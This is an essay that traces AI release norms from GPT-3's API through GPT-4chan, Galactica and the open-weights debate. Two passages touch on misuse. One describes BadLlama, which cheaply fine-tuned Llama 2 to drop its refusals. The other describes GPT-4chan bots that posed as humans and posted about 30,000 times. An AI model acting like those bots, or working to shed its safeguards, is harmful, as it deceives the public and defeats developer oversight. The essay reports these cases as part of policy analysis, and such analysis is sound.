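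Even so, the API gave OpenAI far more control than staged release had. Delaying a larger GPT-2 model had kept it from honest and dishonest users alike. With GPT-3, OpenAI could allow some uses, forbid others and change the rules as it learned more.

### Why nobody copied GPT-3 quickly

These controls would have had little effect if anyone could download an equivalent model, as people could within months of GPT-2's announcement. GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Connor Leahy, the student who had rebuilt GPT-2 and kept it private, now wanted an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers could learn how such models work before more dangerous ones arrived. He told Shevlane that rebuilding GPT-2 had meant plugging parts together, but that GPT-3 had to be split across many machines and he could never have done it alone.

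Leahy's group, EleutherAI, started on free computing power from Google, which could not spare enough chips. The group was ready to give up by December 2020, when CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware if EleutherAI would help test it. A global chip shortage then delayed delivery. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cameron had expected GPT-3's cost to protect it for a year at best, but BLOOM, the BigScience project's open model that matched GPT-3 in size, did not appear until July 2022.

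Leahy thought OpenAI was protecting the wrong thing. In his view, nearly all the damage came from the published finding that a language model gains new abilities simply by being made bigger. OpenAI could close a customer's account but could not take back that finding, and several well-funded groups soon built similar models.

Most of those groups also kept their weights private. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel sold access to their models under rules much like OpenAI's. AI21 had evidently studied those rules closely, because the company's own name in its terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Huawei and Google's sister company DeepMind built large models for research and kept them private. Companies could make money by following OpenAI's example, so adoption alone does not show that any of them felt obliged to. Still, the pattern looks like a norm spreading,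 and Robin said OpenAI had published its rules partly to influence others.

### Researchers ask for more than an API

Academics, who had complained in 2019 that they could not study the full GPT-2, fared better with GPT-3. About four months after the launch, Cameron said that more than 15 universities were using the API, compared with the four outside groups that had worked on GPT-2. Researchers used the API to show that GPT-3 reproduced prejudice against Muslims and to test how truthfully it answered questions.

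By September 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic programme, which was admitting very few at first and giving priority to work on fairness. OpenAI kept its general waiting list until November 2021. Those who got in had monthly quotas, and one researcher told Shevlane about a student who had to work out which experiments she could run before the quota reset.

The more serious complaint was that outside researchers could not inspect GPT-3's weights or the activity inside the network, or compare versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI did not publish the training data either, so when GPT-3 solved what seemed to be a new problem, outsiders could not check whether the answer had been in its data. BigScience cited these restrictions as reasons for building an open model. Robin replied that researchers still had plenty to learn from smaller models they could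 download.

OpenAI widened access to GPT-3, and in December 2021 it let users fine-tune the model on their own data. It did not release the weights or the dataset, so critics who wanted those built a rival model.

### PULSE and the argument about biased data

While OpenAI was launching its API, researchers were arguing over PULSE, a model from Duke University whose code anyone could download. It turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. *PULSE* (Menon et al., 2020) explains that the program searches the faces an image generator can produce until it finds a realistic one that would match the blurred picture if shrunk, so the result is an imaginary person.

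When someone gave PULSE a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. On 20 June 2020, Brad Wyble of Penn State University tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI, as Synced (2020) reported. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, replied that the data caused the bias, because the generator had learned from mostly white faces. He said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

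Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing". VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reported that she pointed LeCun to a tutorial where she had argued that bias is about more than data. LeCun also said that bias was much more serious in a deployed product than in an academic paper. The argument became heated, and LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter.

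LeCun was probably right about the immediate cause. PULSE's developers also blamed the data, and when they trained the system on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article in an AI newsletter. But LeCun's explanation left out people's decisions to use the original collection and to publish the system without warning users about the results.

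The authors then changed their documentation, apparently in two steps. In notes preserved in GitHub's copy of *PULSE*, they admitted that the system produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. In a version of the notes preserved by Ecosyste.ms, they announced a model card and a new section of the paper on bias. The abstract of the conference paper had not mentioned bias, but the revised abstract mentions both additions.

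The authors wrote that they were addressing concerns about bias, so the connection with the criticism is unusually clear. But they left the code online. The Gradient concluded that model cards were particularly relevant to applied research like this. Gebru had helped to invent model cards at Google. In 2025, labs faced much larger disputes over launching models without safety documents.

### NeurIPS asks authors about harm

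LeCun's distinction between papers and products was already under challenge at NeurIPS. The organisers of the 2020 conference told authors to add a statement on how their work might benefit or harm society. Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed this in 2018, arguing that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their research and ignored its dangers. The organisers were also responding to a public dispute on Twitter, where people had attacked several papers from the 2019 conference, including one about generating a picture of a person's face from their voice. An organiser told Shevlane that the previous year's committee had passed on the problem as something they had to deal with.

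Researchers whose work was purely theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply, but about 90% of papers included a real statement, with an average length of seven sentences. A poor statement was not grounds for rejection, though a good one might help a paper that raised ethical concerns. Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics specialists, who reviewed thirteen in 2020. The conference rejected four of those thirteen and accepted about 1,900 papers in all.

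Many authors resented writing impact statements. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one said in a survey. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, on which authors indicated whether they had discussed possible negative effects anywhere in the paper. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers, accepted eight papers on condition that changes were made and rejected another. Other big AI conferences, including ICLR and CVPR, adopted their own versions of the process.

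Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers and concluded that the process mainly changed what authors wrote. One paper in 2021 described a way to identify people by how they play chess, which might also work on their writing. The conference accepted it after the authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings first. A paper on controlling text generators satisfied an ethics reviewer by copying some of the reviewer's own wording. At ICLR, a reviewer criticised a statement that very advanced AI might escape human control, and the authors replaced it with one saying they foresaw no negative social impact.

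Shevlane gives several reasons why conferences could do little more. Most papers make a small improvement to a general method, so the effects of any one paper are hard to predict. Authors avoid opinions that might annoy a reviewer. Organisers can reject a paper, but rejection is so severe that they rarely use it on ethical grounds, and they have no power over anyone who later uses the method. Researchers also commonly post their papers online before a conference accepts them. OpenAI, for example, had published its GPT-3 paper in May and was already selling access by the time NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award, so rejecting the paper would not have changed who could use the model.

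The table summarises Shevlane's comparison of the three attempts to make researchers take account of risk when sharing their work.

| | Staged release of GPT-2 | GPT-3 API | Conference statements and ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent misuse | Prevent misuse | Make researchers think about harm |
| Source of power | OpenAI had the model first | OpenAI had the model first and ran it on its own servers | Researchers needed to pass peer review |
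| What could change | When each model came out | Which uses OpenAI allowed | What authors wrote |
| How people learned about risks | Watching public forums; outside studies | Watching customers' use; outside studies | Authors' reflections; advice from ethics reviewers |

Shevlane argues that in all three cases the people in charge concentrated on the risks they could control. None of them dealt with the gradual build-up of AI capabilities across the field, which may be the greatest danger. Shevlane did not measure whether writing about harm changed researchers' later choices, so the conference rules may have had a slower effect that the reviews don't capture.

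### The dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*

In October 2020 Gebru and several co-authors submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to a conference on fairness in computing. The co-authors included Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with her, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper asked whether language models could be too big.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change are often the least likely to benefit. They also argued that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily diverse, because some groups write much more of the internet than others. OpenAI, for instance, had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men. They added that such collections are too large for anyone to document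 properly.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" in the title comes from a third argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning and may trust fluent text that no one is accountable for. The researchers recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs before building a model and put more effort into choosing and documenting data. They questioned the decision to build ever larger models but said little about whether a finished model should be open or closed.

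In November a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, later told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks. He said it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased.

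The point about efficiency had some merit. In 2021 Google researchers calculated that a widely quoted estimate of the emissions from developing one language model, which the paper cited, was about 88 times too high. But they published that correction after the dispute, and authors usually add missing references when they revise a paper. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Google employees also disputed Dean's account of the rules, saying that reviewers had approved nearly half of recent papers with a day's notice or less.

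Gebru asked Google to tell her who had criticised the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if it did not, she would agree on a date to leave after a transition. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing that email as a reason not to wait. Dean maintained that she had resigned, but Gebru said that Google had fired her.

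Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised to examine what had happened. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files. At least two engineers resigned over Gebru's treatment. The conference that published the paper suspended Google's sponsorship, and one academic turned down a $60,000 research grant from the company.

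The dispute did more damage to Google's staffing and reputation than withholding GPT-2 had done to OpenAI's. But the protest was about whether a company may suppress its employees' research, and the changes that followed concerned papers and personnel. Dean announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures. Reuters heard a recording of a February staff meeting at which managers promised to make paper approval smoother and more consistent by the middle of the year. Researchers would get a questionnaire for judging whether their work needed extra checks, and managers expected that most papers would not need them.

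Google had been tightening its review of research before the dispute. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had added a check on "sensitive topics" earlier that year, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis. Reviewers had asked researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in at least one paper. The February promises are fairly good evidence that protest changed Google's procedures, but not that its researchers became freer to criticise its products.

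There is little sign that Google changed how it released models after the dispute. Beforehand, it had published the weights of T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters, but withheld those of its chatbot. Afterwards, it kept publishing models related to T5 and withheld its larger conversational and general-purpose models. It demonstrated a new chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and provided a model card but did not release the weights. Google may have withheld these models for safety reasons, but it also had a search business to protect. In December 2022, according to CNBC, Dean told employees that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

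## 2022: GPT-4chan is restricted and Galactica is withdrawn

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, posted a video about a language model he called the worst AI ever. He had started with GPT-J, a free model from EleutherAI, the group trying to build an open version of GPT-3. He trained it further on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users are openly racist, antisemitic or misogynist. He named the result GPT-4chan and put it on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it.

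OpenAI's checks on its customers would have stopped Kilcher from doing this with GPT-3, but EleutherAI had no such power over people who had downloaded GPT-J. Only Hugging Face, which hosted GPT-4chan, could easily restrict it, and the company had not yet worked out how to do so.

### Thirty thousand posts

Other researchers had already published 134.5 million posts from the board for study, covering three and a half years. Kilcher trained his model on these posts, then set up bots that used the model to post on the same board while posing as people. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), nine bots posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. In total, the bots posted about 30,000 times over two days.

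Users soon noticed that someone apparently in the Seychelles was posting in every thread. Some suspected a government agent or a whole team. *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022) explains that empty posts gave the bots away. The model had learned from people who posted pictures without text, but the bots could not post pictures. After Kilcher switched them off, users went on accusing one another of being bots. Eric Zelikman had predicted similar confusion when he opposed GPT-2's full release.

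Kilcher published the model, code for running it on a server, and a website where people could try it. He did not publish the bots' code, and he asked researchers who wanted records of the bots' conversations to contact him. In the model card, he warned that the model would very probably produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits, but users could ignore this advice.

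### Hugging Face adds a gate, then blocks downloads

On the day the video came out, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, alerted Margaret Mitchell on Twitter. Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, then worked at Hugging Face. An argument also began on the model's page, where Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, started a discussion titled *Decision to Post* under the username KCramer. Cramer accepted that someone might train a model on 4chan and test it, but asked why Kilcher had let it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. She had tried the online demo four times with harmless text, and three of the replies were offensive or bizarre. One was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

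Oakden-Rayner was more concerned that anyone could download the model, and proposed borrowing from the rules for access to sensitive medical data. Researchers who want such data often have to register, describe their project and sign an agreement on how they will use it. For MIMIC, one such dataset, they must also pass a course in research ethics. Oakden-Rayner wanted similar rules for any model that might do harm, and wanted the hosting platform to review models and restrict the harmful ones.

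Kilcher replied that Hugging Face was only storing the model and that its page was the wrong place for this discussion. He asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first defended keeping the model available. He wrote that the company had debated the matter internally and decided that the model might help researchers study toxic text and the weaknesses of existing tests. The model card was clear about the dangers, and Hugging Face had turned off the demo on the page.

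Delangue also said that his staff were working on a way to "gate" such models. Several people answered that Hugging Face should take GPT-4chan down until the gate was ready, since it had already been downloaded more than a thousand times. On 7 June Delangue announced that the company had rushed out a first version of gating and applied it to GPT-4chan. When one researcher complained that they still couldn't load the model, another user posted links to a copy on the Internet Archive.

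Soon afterwards Hugging Face blocked all downloads but kept the model's page and discussion online. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), and several had posted copies elsewhere. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reported that Hugging Face later made the block permanent because it could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

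This is one of the clearest cases of a public argument changing access to a model. Within days, Hugging Face went from defending open downloads to gating them and then blocking them, and Delangue discussed the changes with the critics as he made them. But Hugging Face was already working on gating before the dispute. Kilcher had asked the company before the release how he should share the model, and one of its employees, Lewis Tunstall, later said that the gating feature had not been ready. Tunstall thought Hugging Face should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. The dispute sped up the feature and probably caused the block, which went beyond what Hugging Face had planned.

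### Was the model dangerous?

Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said the bots had not hurt anyone on a forum where people expect both bots and abuse, and that their output was mild by 4chan's standards. He also thought the model would be useless for a targeted hate campaign because it was hard to keep on one subject.

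Kilcher's argument that GPT-4chan added little to what people could already do was partly right. The original model and the 4chan posts were freely available, and anyone who knew how to fine-tune a model could have combined them. But Kilcher had spent about three months on the project, and the download saved other people much of that work. He held back the bot code, which he said was the hard part of the engineering, though The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) noted that people with coding knowledge could have rebuilt it.

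The critics had no documented victim. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was so easy to foresee that nobody needed to wait for it. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, worried that a coordinated group could produce far more than the 30,000 posts one person had produced in a few days. These are reasons for a platform to be careful with a model that somebody has already used in this way, but they are not evidence that the download itself did any damage.

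Kilcher also claimed a scientific result. GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Andrey Kurenkov pointed out in The Gradient that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. A model could therefore improve its score by losing some of what it had learned and answering more randomly. The result was better evidence about the test than about GPT-4chan's honesty, and Kilcher later said that this had been his point. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, regarded the result as a legitimate contribution to research.

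Kilcher could have made the same contribution without an open download. Kurenkov observed that Kilcher was already asking researchers to contact him for the bots' records and could have done the same with the model. People who wanted ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech for training filters, were asked to fill in a form first. Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise anything, it would be his decision to start the project at all.

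### Hundreds of researchers sign a letter

On 21 June, two weeks after Hugging Face gated the model, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published a statement condemning Kilcher. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but said that posting its output deceptively on a public forum was irresponsible and deserved censure. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Joelle Pineau, who helped run Meta's AI research; the head of Cohere; and employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

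Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but also disliked the letter. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he thought that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" and that there must be more civil and practical responses. Vee pointed out that the signatories mostly worked for universities and technology companies, but spoke for an "AI community" that now included thousands of hobbyists who had never agreed to its rules. Vee also asked who else was responsible, since Kilcher had relied on a free model, a free dataset and a free host.

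Tran's objection is fair as far as tone goes, and either side of a dispute can turn abusive. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse after criticising Kilcher, who condemned it. But the signatories objected to what Kilcher had done, not to his being independent, and few, if any, established labs had done the same.

That also makes the letter weak evidence of a release norm. The companies' employees gave up almost nothing by signing it, because their employers had no plans to run hate-speech bots. The letter condemned the posts but made no demand about who should be able to download such models, which was the question Hugging Face had faced. It also had little power over Kilcher. A university can refuse to approve an experiment and a company can dismiss an employee, but he had done the project on his own, and his video had about 143,000 views within ten days.

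### What became of gating

After improvising its response to GPT-4chan, Hugging Face published content guidelines and expanded its code of conduct in August 2022. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) connects these changes to the GPT-4chan case. The guidelines set out a process for dealing with high-risk models, so that the company would have one in place before the next dispute.

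Gating also spread on Hugging Face, though only to a small part of the platform. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the platform's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Its data on access restrictions cover 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Gated models made up almost none of the downloads in this sample up to 2022, and about 3.6% by 2025.

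| Share of downloads in the sample | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that required users to accept conditions | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Models that also required users to share information about themselves | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The growth has not been steady. Models that only required users to accept conditions made up 3.3% of downloads in 2024, a larger share than in 2025. These figures measure downloads, not the number of gated models, and people may avoid models that require them to apply for access. Still, most downloads from the platform involve no gate.

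People who encounter a gated model often have trouble getting access to it. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted the problems users raised in Hugging Face discussions. Access permission came up 85 times, mostly in requests to use a model, compared with 61 discussions about running a model from code and 60 about deploying one.

In 2025, about two thirds of the gated downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample required users only to accept conditions, not to explain a project to a reviewer as Oakden-Rayner had in mind. One of the best-known gated families, Meta's Llama, consists of general-purpose models that were not designed to be offensive. Companies have their own reasons to want users to agree to their licences, and a gate secures that agreement even if it does little to stop misuse.

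### Norms written in advance

Liang and Reich had been working on release norms before GPT-4chan appeared. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published on 17 May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses, should stop setting their release policies alone. They reasoned that one careless developer could do a lot of damage, that labs that didn't share their experience would each have to discover the same harms, and that competition gave every lab a reason to spend too little on safety.

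They suggested a review board that would decide individual cases and build up norms from those decisions, rather than a single correct level of openness. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share and which research it considered most important. A researcher would then submit a two- or three-page proposal saying what access the project needed and how it would handle ethical and security risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess the proposal, and the board would make a recommendation. The developer could reject the recommendation, but the rejection would be public.

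The plan's advantages were that reviewers could judge a particular project instead of arguing about openness in general, and that a researcher might get a model's weights when the public got only an API. But developers would have had to volunteer for it, and it covered only research access, not products or public demos. It also would not have prevented GPT-4chan, because Kilcher did not need anyone's permission to download GPT-J.

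No such board came to govern the large labs' releases, and their policies continued to differ widely. A later brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described Google DeepMind's Flamingo as fully closed, OpenAI's GPT-4 as available only as a black box, and Meta's Llama 2 as more open, with widely available weights. Liang and colleagues had said they did not expect developers to agree on a policy. They had hoped developers would share a way of deciding, but that did not happen either.

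On 2 June, the day before Kilcher's video, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint principles for deploying language models. The companies recommended that developers prohibit misuse and enforce the ban with measures such as filters, monitoring and approval of customers' products. They also recommended that developers reduce unintended harm, document known weaknesses and share what they learn about safety.

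The principles mostly described what the three companies, which all sold API access, were already doing. They were easier to follow than the Stanford plan because they gave outsiders no say in a release, but for the same reason they could do little to restrain a company that wanted to launch something. They were also of little use to developers that publish their weights, because those developers cannot monitor how people use their models. Meta, which soon faced its own dispute, was one of these developers.

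### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta launched a demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and made the model available to researchers. Galactica's training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta said the model could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins.

Scientists began asking Galactica about subjects they knew. Michael Black, the director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found that every answer he got was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, Vice reported. Some answers cited papers that did not exist and credited them to real researchers. Black called this dangerous and predicted "an era of deep scientific fakes", in which readers would struggle to tell real science from text that imitated its style.

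Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, found that Galactica returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. So Meta had taken some precautions, but they blocked legitimate research topics and did not stop false citations.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica on Twitter, arguing that the misuse of language models people had worried about for years had largely not happened. This was a reasonable response to predictions of mass disinformation, but it didn't address Black's finding that someone using Galactica as Meta intended could still get a false reference.

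Early on Thursday 17 November, Meta took the Galactica demo down, saying it had "paused" it and thanking people for their feedback. LeCun wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

The criticism almost certainly caused the withdrawal, given the timing, Meta's mention of feedback and LeCun's complaint. But Meta removed only the demo, and researchers could still get the model, so anyone determined to mass-produce fake papers lost very little. The withdrawal mainly protected casual users who might have believed what they read, and Meta from more embarrassing screenshots.

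Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, sympathised with both sides in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). He admired the research but wished Meta had assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly, perhaps by giving a limited group access first. He also thought people were harder on Galactica because they distrusted Meta. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with few safeguards a few months earlier and met little criticism. Ng did not think the harsher treatment of Meta was necessarily unfair, since a company's record matters and a large company can reach far more people with a product.

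### Why LLaMA had an application form

Meta released its next major language model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, but researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. When asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. He said he meant Galactica.

In an interview with VentureBeat (2023) a year after the withdrawal, Pineau said Galactica had been a research project, but people had treated it as a product that would write their papers for them. She said Meta had taken down the demo so that it would not mislead anyone. Meta had also not provided a guide to responsible use with the model, something "we've learned to do", and she said the lessons had gone into the next generation of models. If she were releasing Galactica again, she said, she would manage the release.

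Two senior people at Meta had now cited the Galactica dispute as a reason for a later decision, but they drew different lessons from it. Pineau described a mistake about what users would expect, while LeCun described a way to avoid abuse from critics and gave no sign that he thought the critics had been right.

In May 2022, six months before the Galactica demo, Meta had already made researchers apply for access to the largest version of OPT, its copy of GPT-3. The Galactica affair may therefore have led Meta to reuse this method for LLaMA. The application requirement restricted access only briefly, since someone leaked LLaMA's weights within about a week. Meta still released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023.

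An application form was also poorly suited to Black's main complaint about false science reaching people who might trust it, because the form only controlled who got the weights. Meta could have addressed the complaint by testing the demo with specialists or promising less. The guides to responsible use were more relevant, though developers could ignore them just as Kilcher's users could ignore his model card.

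### ChatGPT stays online

On 30 November, thirteen days after Meta withdrew Galactica's demo, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Like Galactica, it produced made-up facts in a confident tone. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement and said the problem would be hard to fix. People soon found many examples, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT online, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

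Galactica's withdrawal does not seem to have established a norm against offering the public a model that invents facts, since OpenAI did so with ChatGPT and gained one of the fastest-growing products in history. Accuracy does not easily explain why the two models fared so differently. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had invented facts less often than other models because Meta had trained it on scientific literature. She had an interest in defending it and gave no figures in the interview, but the critics had not shown that it was unusually inaccurate either.

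Meta and OpenAI both offered a free demo on their own servers and could have closed it at any time, so the form of release doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI warned users about false answers, but Galactica's website had carried a similar warning.

What each company had promised better explains the milder reaction to ChatGPT. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for scientific work, where one false citation can make a document worthless, and its first prominent testers were scientists who could spot one. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general conversational assistant, and people who wanted a poem, a recipe or help with an email didn't need it to know the computer vision literature. Meta's reputation also hurt Galactica's reception, as Ng had suggested, and the company's BlenderBot chatbot had made offensive and untrue statements in a public demo three months earlier.

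Many people criticised ChatGPT too, so the reaction alone does not explain why OpenAI kept it online when Meta withdrew Galactica. OpenAI had much more to lose from a withdrawal. Galactica was a research demo with no revenue, and Meta could end a few days of bad publicity by closing a web page. ChatGPT was a product that millions of people wanted, and OpenAI's business already depended on selling access to its models. OpenAI could respond to complaints by adjusting the system while people went on using it.

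Users' expectations then changed quickly. By late 2023, Pineau said, the inventions that had shocked people in Galactica would hardly have been news.

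## 2023–2026: The argument over publishing model weights

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced its LLaMA language models and invited researchers to apply for them, someone leaked the weights to the public. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down. On 18 July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) credits the two releases with inspiring many variants, and open-weight models from other companies soon followed.

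### From a leak to a strategy

The leak did not make Meta more protective of its models, although some people wanted it to. In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of distributing LLaMA. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2, along with a description of its safety tests and a guide to responsible use. The licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which had more to do with Meta's largest competitors than with safety.

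Zuckerberg gave his reasons a year later in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses little by giving them away, and he did not want its products to depend on a platform that a competitor controlled. Meta also said that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B model for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

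In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) calls this kind of motive "strategic market openness" and links it to the intense competition to lead in AI. This motive explains the release of Llama 2 better than the public arguments do. The leak probably contributed to the release by showing how many people would build on a free Meta model and by leaving Meta with less to protect.

### The case for open weights, and the case against

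Supporters of open weights made their best-known joint appeal in October 2023, when Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* just before a government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, accepted that people could abuse open models but said this was also true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight corporate control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

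LeCun worried most that a few companies would control the AI systems through which he expected people to get much of their information. He thought this would be a catastrophe, and accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would bring it about. Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models.

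Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that Ng's theory did not fit his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the risk of extinction. He has compared publishing the weights of very large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, thought that open models had done a lot of good so far, but that publication would become too dangerous at some level of ability. Because publication could not be undone, he did not want companies to decide alone when AI had reached that level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that publishing AI was unwise.

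The critics had good evidence that safeguards can be removed once a model's weights are public. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the chat version of Llama 2 until it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The model kept its general abilities. The same method would work on a more dangerous model, so a developer who publishes the weights cannot rely on trained refusals. Llama 2 could not do much damage in anyone's hands, so the experiment did not show that Meta had been reckless.

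The two camps traded insults but agreed on a good deal. Nearly everyone accepted that publication is irreversible and that current open models were useful. They disagreed about how soon models would become dangerous and whether a handful of companies could be trusted with sole control of them. Even so, the positions could be close. Elizabeth Seger led a widely cited 2023 study of the dangers of publishing highly capable models. In 2026, at the Tony Blair Institute, she said that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America (2026).

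Each camp also had money at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, the company that gained most from open weights, and the labs that warned against them sold access to closed models. Hinton and Bengio had no such product, and neither did many of the academics who signed Mozilla's statement.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed assessing open models by their marginal risk, which is the extra risk they create beyond what people could already do with closed models and older technology such as web search. Much of the argument over publishing weights was about whether open models were dangerous, which is the wrong comparison if people can do the same damage without them.

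"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology. One of its examples was that someone might use an open model to find flaws in software and then exploit them.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. In this case attackers would have a model search code for flaws.
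2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers already search code by hand and with programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes.
3. Describe the existing defences. Software makers use the same tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and issue fixes.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 there was little sign that attackers had succeeded with them where the older tools failed.
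5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Software makers can run the same model on their own code before they release it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether defenders will adopt the models as quickly as attackers do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low at the time. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce. Most of the studies they examined had skipped some of the steps, so they thought there was too little evidence to reach a general conclusion about open models.

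The method made the debate more precise, but each published model becomes part of what is already available, so the next one can always seem to add very little danger. Ten releases could together increase the danger greatly even if each passed the test. The method's answers also go out of date quickly, as they did for software flaws by 2026.

### The US review and California's SB 1047

The US government adopted this way of thinking. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published its conclusions on 30 July 2024. The agency considered marginal risks and benefits and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the most capable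 models, decide what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to act if one appeared.

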